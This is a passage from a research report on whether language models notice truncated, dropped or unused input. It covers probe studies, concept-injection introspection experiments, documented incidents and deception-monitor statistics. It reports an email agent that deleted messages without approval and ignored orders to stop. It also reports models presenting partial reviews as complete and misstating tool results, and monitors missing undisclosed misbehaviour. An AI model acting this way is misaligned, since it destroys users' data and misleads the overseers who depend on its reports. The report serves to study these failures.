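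The analogy is weaker when a model judges whether it knows an answer by how hard the question looks. An obscure question about rodeos looks hard to anyone, so a model could predict failure without consulting its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by comparing two models trained on different data. On questions that only the first model could answer, its average P(IK) was 46%, and the second model's was 41%. On questions that only the second could answer, the first averaged 41% and the second 48%. Only about 6 points of P(IK) therefore reflected what a particular model knew. The engineer's question about unrepaired defects looks equally hard whether the model has 172 pages or 300, so its difficulty doesn't help the model detect that pages were cut. Concept injection, in which researchers plant a pattern in a model's activations and ask whether it notices, tests introspection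 more directly.

When a model only partly knows a fact, its sampled answers also tend to disagree, as with the two replies that named Mauvoisin, but a truncated report may cause no disagreement. If the first 172 pages describe 11 unrepaired defects, a careful model could list the same 11 in all ten samples. P(True) would be high because every item matches the text, even though the list is incomplete.

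Training also affects the two abilities differently. Pretraining corrects a model that is overconfident about facts, as Nakkiran and colleagues argue, because facts keep recurring in the text it has to predict. A harness cuts files after the model is in use, so the model gets no comparable feedback about how often cuts happen unless post-training imitates them.

The analogy is closer for degraded use, because a model could hesitate over evidence it has half overlooked just as it does over a half-remembered fact. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models' stated confidence when the evidence was easy to see and when other material buried it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more in both conditions. Its confidence in these answers averaged about 98% both times, but only 83% were right with clear evidence and 81% with buried evidence.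 With buried evidence, it gave five answers a confidence of between 60% and 89%, and four of them were wrong. Its rare doubts were therefore informative, but 22 of its 118 high-confidence answers were also wrong. Claude Fable 5 was nearly calibrated when the evidence was clear but mildly overconfident when it was buried, because its confidence did not fall enough to match its accuracy.

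## Signals inside the network and whether models can report them

A model's answer doesn't show whether it missed a cut in its input or detected the cut and didn't mention it. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by examining the numbers the network computes while processing the input. They can also investigate whether the model has any access to those numbers.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from these activations. To build a probe that detects truncation, researchers would run a model on several hundred complete and truncated reports, record the activations just before it answers, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They would then test it on new reports.

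The simplest probe needs only two averages. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for truncated reports and (1, 5) for complete ones. The averages differ only in the first number, so the probe scores new reports along that direction. A report with activations (2.6, 9) scores 2.6, which is above the midpoint of 2, so the probe classifies it as truncated. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the method is the same.

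A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Activations encode many properties of a text, including its length. If truncated reports are shorter, a probe could distinguish them from complete ones by length alone, even if nothing in the model treats a short report as incomplete.

One control is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on *SelfAware*, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions taken from different sources, and found that a classifier given only the words of each question could separate the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe with the same score on this dataset might have learned only vocabulary. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can shift its activations along the probe's direction and see whether its answers change.

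### Locating a passage and judging that enough has arrived

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind, and examined how models fail to use information in long inputs. The researchers gave open models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B a list of 100 pairs of random strings and asked for the partner of one string. In another task, the models had to answer a question using one of 30 documents. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict the position of the right pair or document from that layer's activations.

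In the string task, the probe on the best layer was almost always right, even when the model gave the wrong string or said there was no match. Guessing would have been right 1% of the time, and random strings offer no clues in their wording. In the document task, the best probe was also right more often than the model. Lu and colleagues called this gap "know but don't tell".

The name slightly overstates the result, because finding a passage is easier than using it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could locate the right pair and then fail to copy a long random string. They also didn't change the activations to test whether the answers depended on them. The result does show that a passage can leave a clear trace in the network and still not reach the answer, which we wouldn't expect from the simplified account of diluted attention. The trace also carried some information about success,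 since the model answered correctly less often when the probe peaked at a later layer.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop*, looked for a signal that a model has read enough to answer. They also presented the work as *Language Models (Mostly) Know When to Stop Reading*. They fed documents to four models a tenth at a time, and labelled the text so far as sufficient once it included the passage with the answer. They then trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads and combined the best ones. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether it had enough information. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

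| Model | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.3 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 8B | 89.8 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1 | 83.1 |

The answers were spread evenly through the documents, so always replying "sufficient" would score about 70. A rule based only on the fraction of the document that had arrived would score nearly 80. Against these baselines, asking the two smaller models was useless, and asking the 14B model was no better than knowing how much of the document it had read. Only the largest model's replies were clearly informative. The probes beat both baselines, although they may have learned partly from the amount of text.

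*The Model Knows When to Stop* (Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues, 2026) also found that asking models when to stop reading was less reliable than using a rule based on the text they generated and its token probabilities. On 250 needle-in-a-haystack questions, five models that decided in words stopped too early in 8.4% to 45.6% of cases, while the rule stopped too early in 0% to 12%.

Neither signal would necessarily help with the dam report. A model can answer a question about one fact once it has read the relevant passage, but it has to read the whole report to list every unrepaired defect. A probe trained on single-fact questions could easily classify the input as "sufficient" on page 40.

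### Passages that lack the answer

The probe studies closest to the problem of missing input use passages that don't contain the answer. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four sets of questions about passages. In two of the sets, the unanswerable examples came from replacing the passage that contained the answer with a similar one that didn't.

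The researchers subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones at many layers and positions, which gave them many candidate directions. They added each direction to the activations and kept the one that most increased the probability that the model would begin the word "unanswerable". Classifying new questions by their activations along that direction gave F1 scores between 75.9% and 96.4%.

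An ordinary classifier did slightly better than the single direction on the dataset it was trained on, but much worse on the others. The share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 30.2% on average on new datasets, compared with 7.4% for the single direction. The classifier had probably learned more of its training dataset's quirks.

Lavi and colleagues also tested whether the direction affected behaviour. Adding enough of it made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. This is better evidence than a probe score alone, but they had chosen the direction for its effect on abstention. They had also told the models to abstain when a passage lacked the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly the signal influences a model without that instruction.

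Similar signals appear in other models. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes for six open models on one dataset and tested them on another. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 for maths problems with missing information and 0.77 to 0.90 for questions whose answer was missing from the passage. Probes that detected questions nobody can answer transferred poorly to maths problems. Models may represent these two kinds of question differently, though the researchers consider this unresolved.

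Models may still answer impossible questions even when an internal signal distinguishes them from valid ones. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters, a single direction in each model's activations separated impossible maths and code questions from valid ones before the model had written anything, with an average AUROC of 0.939. Difficulty didn't explain the result, because the same method separated hard valid questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61. Length explained at most part of it, since the AUROC was still 0.80 on maths problems matched for length.

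Models trained to refuse harmful requests also have a direction for refusal. Du and Hu found that the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They conclude that models recognise impossible questions, but that this signal isn't connected to the mechanism that produces refusals.

Declining to help with a crime and pointing out a mathematical error are different replies, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be connected. Du and Hu therefore built another direction from cases in which models did or did not acknowledge that a question was invalid. Its average cosine similarity with the recognition direction was higher, at 0.40, but still far from 1. Adding the recognition direction to Mistral 7B made it treat valid questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. In Qwen3 14B, steering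 worked on code but failed on maths.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker when text is missing. Du and Hu included questions about passages only to test how far their results extended. Adding the direction changed behaviour by just 4 to 24 points on these questions. They couldn't reliably measure the effect of subtracting it, because the models almost never abstained on them to begin with.

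Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the decision to answer or abstain through the network in more detail. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. To calculate a margin, the researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that would begin an abstention. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, models answered when the margin was positive and abstained when it was negative.

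Across ten models and three datasets, this margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. One dataset contained questions that require several documents, with one of those documents removed, much like losing an annex. Missing information usually lowered the margin, but it stayed above zero for 27% of unanswerable questions, meaning the model still favoured answering. This rate ranged from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

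The researchers then identified the components that most influenced the margin, typically about 5% of those in each network. Components in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, while others in later layers pushed it back towards abstaining, but often too weakly. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers.

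A small classifier that read these components directly decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than using the model's own margin, with 2.5 times fewer false abstentions. The components therefore contained useful information that the models partly lost when combining them into a decision. This would be expected if training had rewarded guessing, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test where the bias came from.

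All these signals concern whether a text answers a question, not whether the text is complete, so they might not reveal the cut in the dam report. A judge of sufficient context could miss it too.

### Images that arrived but went unused

Models that describe absent images may also ignore images they do receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They asked each question with and without its image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, the researchers labelled the reply given with the image a mirage. If the model objected that the image was missing when asked without it, they labelled the reply given with the image genuine.

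The researchers then rephrased each question four times and looked for cases in which the label changed. This gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question, but different labels. They trained linear probes on the activations from the replies with images, and also trained a classifier on the text of the replies as a control. The table shows the accuracy of each, where guessing would score 50%:

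| Benchmark | Model | Linear probe | Text only | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | Ovis | 75% | 62% | 97% |
| | Qwen | 72% | 59% | 96% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Ovis | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| | Qwen | 58% | 55% | 79% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | Ovis | 68% | 67% | 71% |
| | Qwen | 57% | 45% | 76% |

The linear probes found a real but modest signal on the radiology questions. On the other two benchmarks, they were sometimes barely better than the text control. On a larger dataset that wasn't limited to matched pairs, the text control scored 77% to 82% for Qwen, compared with 61% to 65% for the linear probe. The paper's claim to have ruled out clues in the wording is therefore too strong.

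The difference probe compares the model's activations with and without the image. Its scores are impressive, but the labels make the task easy. A reply counts as a mirage when it closely matches the reply the model gives without the image, and similar replies produce similar activations. The probe may largely be measuring whether the two replies match, which software could check by comparing the text.

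Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. With textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question and ignores the picture. With a spurious image, it forms false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. To separate the two, they measured how much the question's wording changed the log-probability Ovis gave the right answer. The average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro, +0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Since the wording didn't help with the radiology questions in VQA-RAD, they argue that mirages there must come from spurious images.

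The distinction matters because rewriting the questions in a training set could reduce textual bias but would do little about spurious images. The researchers state that the distinction is still only a hypothesis. When they trained probes separately on questions that people could answer without the picture and on questions that needed it, accuracy was about 60% for both, so the split didn't reveal two cleaner signals. They didn't look directly for a false image in the activations. The probes also read activations from cases where the image was present, so they can't show whether GPT-5.1 or any other model internally registers that an image is missing.

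### Concept injection

A probe lets researchers read a model's internal state. Introspection would require the model to report that state itself, and the state to cause the report. A model could truthfully write "I may have overlooked something in the middle of this document" because it has learned that language models often do. That would not be introspection, because the model would write the same thing whatever had happened inside it.

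Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study by Anthropic, tested this by changing a model's internal state and asking about it. The method, concept injection, has three steps:

1. Record the model's activations as it is about to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a vector that represents "bread".
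2. Start a new conversation that never mentions bread. Explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply.

The conversation's text is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't guess from its input whether there was one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives in full a version of the prompt in which the researcher also tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injection.

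A report counted as correct only if the model confirmed that it detected a thought, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the concept, and wrote coherently. The order matters because a model influenced by the vector might start writing about bread and then infer from its own words that something was wrong. In one excluded case, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer.

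Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. When such a model reports an injected thought, it is very likely to be right, but its denials are much less informative. With a 20% success rate and no false alarms, a model given 100 trials, 50 of them with injections, would report 10 injections and deny 90, and 40 of the denials would be wrong.

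Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to answer "yes" by injecting them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. "Yes" replies didn't increase. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because that let it talk about bread. When it could name any concept after denying that it detected a thought, it still detected 18% of injections.

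The model's answers depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. An engineer who asks about unrepaired defects gives the model even less reason to examine its own processing.

### Replications and objections

Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the basic result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found similar signals in two larger models. It injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so the vector was no longer added when the model answered. It also looked at the probabilities of possible replies, which can reveal detection too weak to appear in the reply itself.

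*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated the detection in two large open models but argues that the models only detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Their most common wrong guess was "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. They can still guess correctly because the vector makes its own concept more likely to come up. Lindsey's results partly fit this account, since Claude also sometimes reported a thought when the injected vector was random, and the words it named followed no clear pattern.

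This objection is only partial, because the paper accepts that noticing a disturbance can count as introspection. Its controls also show that injection at some layers affects the answer to the question about thoughts specifically, while at others it just produces more "yes" replies.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a more serious objection. In Lindsey's test, only the trials with an injection contain anything unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting any irregularity, including one in the text. They added trials in which they did not alter the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

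Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the original test, detecting a fair number of injected thoughts with few false alarms. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been manipulated. With "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated prompts. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result but also failed this harder test.

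Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original test can't establish introspection, not that models lack it, and they couldn't test Claude. *Latent Introspection* also acknowledges that it hasn't shown whether its signal would pass the harder test. Another experiment by Lindsey partly addresses the criticism. He injected a concept while a Claude model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. The models often did both correctly, so the injected concept hadn't just replaced the text. But each question specified which of the two to report, so the models didn't have to work out where an unexpected concept had come from.

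Singh and colleagues also argue that correct reporting is not enough, and that a model must represent the fact that it is in a certain state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold. The number would cause the report, but few people would call that self-monitoring. Lindsey has a similar requirement and acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet it.

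For input failures, the stricter standard matters less than the confusion between text and internal state. Even a crude alarm for irregularities would help the engineer if it went off when pages were missing or unused. But if the model couldn't distinguish a problem in its input from one in its processing, the engineer wouldn't know whether to upload the report again or just repeat the question.

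### Words that the model did not write

A conversation can also attribute words to the model that it never wrote. Lindsey used such words to study how models judge their own earlier output. The researchers asked the model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word, Claude models usually replied that it had been an accident.

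A model could reach that conclusion by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" doesn't fit. To test whether it also used its internal state, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector while the model read the original sentence, before the replaced word. Claude Opus 4.1 then said the word was unintended significantly less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the replaced word, didn't have the same effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on its internal state before the replaced word as well as on the visible text.

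Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a model's report can draw on how it processed earlier text. It also shows that such a report can be wrong, because the model claimed as its own a word it hadn't chosen.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether models recognise longer edits. They asked models for simple preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently. They then put text that the model hadn't written into its side of the conversation and asked it whether all of its earlier words were its own.

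When the inserted text argued against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model recognised 9% to 35% of the edits, depending on where they were. It never disowned an unedited turn. Results varied greatly with the question asked, and with the most helpful wording it recognised 95% of one kind of edit. Warning models in advance that their words might have been edited also helped them detect more edits, but led to more false alarms.

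The models rarely mentioned edits unless someone asked. In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling original turns from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers asked the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replaced turn. Models often returned to the preference they normally expressed, even when they didn't mention an edit.

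Much of the recognition came from clues in the text. Differences in style made Claude models more likely to deny writing a passage. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its judgement. Removing the tags changed the results considerably. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied that it had produced nearly all the coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones.

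These clues work like a broken sentence at the end of a truncated report. They are useful when present, but a model that relies on them isn't reporting on its internal state. Compaction is a more ordinary way for a model's side of a conversation to change, but the study didn't test whether models notice it.

### Reporting that a passage was barely used

Suppose a model receives the whole dam report and adds to its answer that it made little use of page 280. This would count as introspection about its input only if the statement were true and depended on how much the page influenced the answer. It also couldn't be something the model could infer from the text, for example from the page's position near the end of a long document.

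An experiment could test this by changing how much the model uses the page while keeping the text the same. With an open model, researchers could reduce its attention to page 280, confirm that the page now affects the answer less, and ask the model which pages its answer relied on. In other trials, they could reduce attention to a different page, leave attention unchanged, or remove page 280 from the input. A model with the relevant kind of introspection would correctly report which pages it relied on in each trial, and would distinguish a page it had barely used from one it had never received.

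None of the experiments above does this. Xie and colleagues asked models whether they had enough text, which a model can judge from the text alone. The models in Lindsey's experiments reported concepts that researchers had added, not the influence of a passage that was already there.

The closest test concerns conflicts between a supplied text and a model's memory. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), whose work Singh and colleagues re-examined, gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the network favoured the supplied answer and the remembered one, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. The models were then given labelled examples and had to predict the levels. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time.

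Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, giving them only the two names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", without the false statement or the model's later processing. The classifiers were right between 48% and 57% of the time and matched or beat the models in every comparison. The models may therefore have predicted the text's influence from the names alone, perhaps because well-known facts are harder to override.

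## Reports from systems in use

In an experiment, researchers know what they removed or altered, but in everyday use a lost input is discovered only if someone notices a problem and works out the cause. People did so in the four cases below, from 2025 and 2026. Software cut documents short in two of them, compaction probably dropped an instruction in the third, and a bug deleted a model's earlier reasoning in the fourth. OpenAI has also estimated how often its models mislead users in real conversations, but its figures cover much more than input failures.

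### A review of the first fifth of a document

*Silent Truncation* (Bryan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how Bryan asked several AI models to criticise a set of technical documents. One was a Mistral model running on the company's Vibe platform. Whether Bryan uploaded the main document or linked to it, the model received only about the first 45,000 of its roughly 243,000 characters, or about 19%. That portion argues that the proposed design should exist. The model did not receive the design itself, which takes up more than half of the document. When Bryan pasted the same text into the chat window, the model received all of it.

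The text stopped in the middle of a sentence, which was a good clue that it had been cut off. The model still wrote a review, which discussed the historical background and the sources but didn't mention a cut. Someone who didn't know the document would have taken this for a review of the whole.

Bryan became suspicious at the sixth document, which covers a different intellectual tradition in each half. Other models had written plenty about the second half, but Mistral's model wrote nothing about it. When Bryan asked whether it had read the entire document, it replied that it had not. It gave a limit of about 46,666 characters and added, unprompted, that the earlier documents had also arrived incomplete and that it "didn't realize it".

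The model could evidently recognise the truncation once someone asked, much as GPT-4 could find the flaw in a faulty question when asked to judge it. But the conversation can't confirm the model's statement that it hadn't realised earlier. It might have registered the broken sentence at the time and left it out of the review, or it might have noticed only when the question prompted it to re-examine the ending. The source of the figure 46,666 is also unclear. The model may have invented the figure or taken it from a message by the file reader. In the second case, the model had received an explicit notice and not passed it on.

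All of this rests on one user's account, which Bryan drafted with Claude's help from session transcripts and notes. The post doesn't include the transcripts.

The discovery also cast doubt on months of earlier work. Bryan had used reviews from many models to improve the documents but had not consistently uploaded or pasted them, so any favourable review might have covered only an introduction. Several models had also silently rejected a file with an unusual extension until Bryan renamed it as a .txt file.

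### Contracts judged on their first pages

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a tool to identify contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged. The tool sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, a few pages at most. Experts said OpenAI's models can take in more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

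The model may have received a notice of the cut by accident. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the prompt, and the line that inserts the contract ends with a programmer's comment, "Using first 10000 chars to stay within token limits". If the original code had the comment there, it was part of the prompt, and the model received it after every contract. It would have been a poor warning, since it would also have followed short contracts that had not been cut.

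The prompt also told the model to write "Not found" for any detail it couldn't find. For one contract, the model wrote this in every field but still classified the contract as one to cancel. Its reason began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", and it then assumed the contract was for administrative work. The contract was actually for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients.

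The model reported a gap in this case but still flagged the contract. This was more likely because Lavingia had told the model to flag anything that didn't directly support patient care, and a contract with no readable details fits that description. The 10,000-character limit may not have caused the blank record. A contract number usually appears on the first page, so a model that couldn't find one may have received hardly any usable text.

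The limit probably also caused the model to miss contracts related to diversity programmes, though this effect is harder to see. The prompt told the model to flag such contracts, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that information about diversity programmes is unlikely to appear in the first few pages. A list with few diversity contracts looks the same whether the department had few of them or the model never received the pages that described them.

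The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. Nobody has established how much the tool contributed to those decisions. Lavingia said the department ended no contract "without human review". Reporters discovered the cut because they could read the code. Brandon Roberts, one of the journalists, told GIJN, a network for investigative reporters, that also having the tool's results let them see where it had gone wrong.

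### An instruction lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that operates a user's computer, in this case a Mac mini.

The agent began deleting Yue's email without her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept issuing commands. A note on one command described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *Fortune*, reported that it deleted her entire inbox, but the keep list suggests that it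 would have spared some messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete her email.

According to Yue, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. If so, the model may have had no sign that anything was missing, because a summary that omits an instruction can read exactly like the summary of a conversation in which nobody gave it. Better detection by the model would not have helped, but a harness that kept all of the user's messages word for word, as OpenAI's compaction procedure does, would have preserved the instruction.

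Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent orders to stop. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshots don't show which. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes a reply in which Yue told another user that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She wasn't sure she had found them all.

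Yue noticed within minutes because the agent's commands appeared on her phone as it ran them. If she had asked only for a summary of her inbox, and compaction had dropped her request to include messages from her bank, she might never have found out.

### Reasoning that a bug deleted

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a failure that affected many users of its coding agent in spring 2026. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared.

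The missing text was the model's own reasoning, not text from the user, so this is an input failure only in a loose sense. It resembles one from the model's side, though, because the edits and tool calls remained in the conversation without the reasoning behind them. A model could in principle have noticed this, but Anthropic mentions no case in which one pointed it out. Claude kept working but became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

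Anthropic learned of the problem from users' complaints. The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning had hidden the bug in most of their sessions, and an earlier cut in the model's default reasoning effort was producing similar complaints. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

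Anthropic later asked two models to review the code that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models the bug had affected, did not. A model can therefore sometimes find a fault in a harness by reading its source code, but an agent in an ordinary session doesn't see that code.

### Rates from real conversations

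OpenAI has published the most relevant figures, which measure how often models give deceptive replies. A monitor model reads another model's written reasoning and flags a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents what that model reasoned or did. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 thinking, in conversations representative of real use.

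OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision) and that it caught 84% of deceptive conversations (its recall). If those values held in real traffic, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out, and the true rates of deception would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. But precision depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI measured it on a separate internal dataset without reporting what share of those conversations were deceptive. If that share was 5%, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest conversations. If it did the same in real traffic, about half of its flags for GPT-5 thinking would be false, and that model's true rate would be about 1.3%.

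Later figures rose and then fell. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 7.7% for GPT-5.1 thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 thinking, from large samples of traffic before release. It doesn't explain why the rate for GPT-5.1 was so high.

These percentages cover several kinds of behavior, including false statements about which tools the model ran or what they returned, invented facts and citations, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, cheating on tasks, and claims to be working in the background. Only the first is close to the subject of this report, and OpenAI doesn't give a separate number for it, so the percentages can't be read as rates of input failure. The overall rate can also fall while a model gets worse at handling missing input. GPT-5.2 had a much lower rate than GPT-5.1 but was more willing to answer questions about images that weren't there.

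The monitor also misses the most important cases, those in which the model never detects the failure, because it looks for a mismatch between the reasoning and the reply. If Mistral's model never noticed that Bryan's document broke off, its reasoning and its review would have agreed, and this kind of monitor would not have flagged the review. It could catch a model that noted the broken sentence in its reasoning and then presented the review as complete. The published rates therefore include, at most, some of the failures that a model detected but didn't report.

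For newer models, OpenAI takes real conversations, has the new model write a different final reply, and classifies the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in some categories and worse in others. According to *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's newsletter review of the card, GPT-5.5 less often presented partial answers as complete or made up tool results, but more often gave overconfident answers. Presenting a partial answer as complete is similar to summarising half a report without saying so. OpenAI cautions that these estimates are probably biased, because rerunning the same conversations with GPT-5.4 gave different rates from those in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

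OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a similar method to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. The monitor found low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't comparable with the much lower ChatGPT rates, because they cover coding agents and 11 categories of misbehaviour, including overstepping permissions. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the monitor missing more cases.

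### Why silent failures go uncounted

A truncated upload is reported publicly only after several unlikely steps. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that software truncates 10,000 documents without telling users, and that the missing text would have changed the answer for 3,000 of them. If 1 in 10 of the affected users notices that the answer is wrong, 300 cases remain. If 1 in 5 of those users traces the error to missing text rather than an ordinary model mistake, 60 remain. If 1 in 20 of those users writes about it, the public record contains three cases.

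The people who notice these failures are also unusual in being able to check for them. Bryan knew the documents well and had reviews from other models for comparison. ProPublica's reporters had the code, and Anthropic's engineers could inspect their own software. Many people upload a long document because they don't have time to read it, and they have nothing to check the answer against.

Good behaviour by a model is even less likely to reach the public. If a model replies that a file seems to stop on page 172, the user uploads it again and has nothing to report. A collection of incidents will therefore contain many silent failures and few correct warnings, whatever the true proportions are, so nobody can use it to calculate how often models catch these failures or to rank companies. OpenAI's samples of ChatGPT conversations come only from users who allow it to use their data, which probably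 leaves out many confidential documents.

Case reports can still show that a failure happens in a real product, and one reliable report is enough to refute a claim that users always get a warning. They also reveal details that laboratory tests leave out, such as a document that arrives complete when a user pastes it but loses four-fifths of its text when the same user uploads it.

The companies that run these products could produce much better numbers. They could sample conversations in which their software truncated an input, count how many replies mention missing text, and do the same for inputs that arrived whole. That would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for real use, though only for cuts made by the company's own software.

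## Training models to admit that input is missing

During training, a developer can remove part of a model's input and reward the model for pointing out the gap. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported large improvements. Four months later, when a prompt demanded a strict output format, GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing charts as often as o3, which predated this training.

### GPT-5 and the missing charts

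OpenAI trained GPT-5 thinking on tasks based on situations in which earlier reasoning models had often deceived users. The tasks were partly or entirely impossible, and the model was rewarded for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model didn't have. In other tasks, the researchers disabled a tool such as the web browser or made it return error codes. They also deleted important content from users' requests, such as the image that a question was about.

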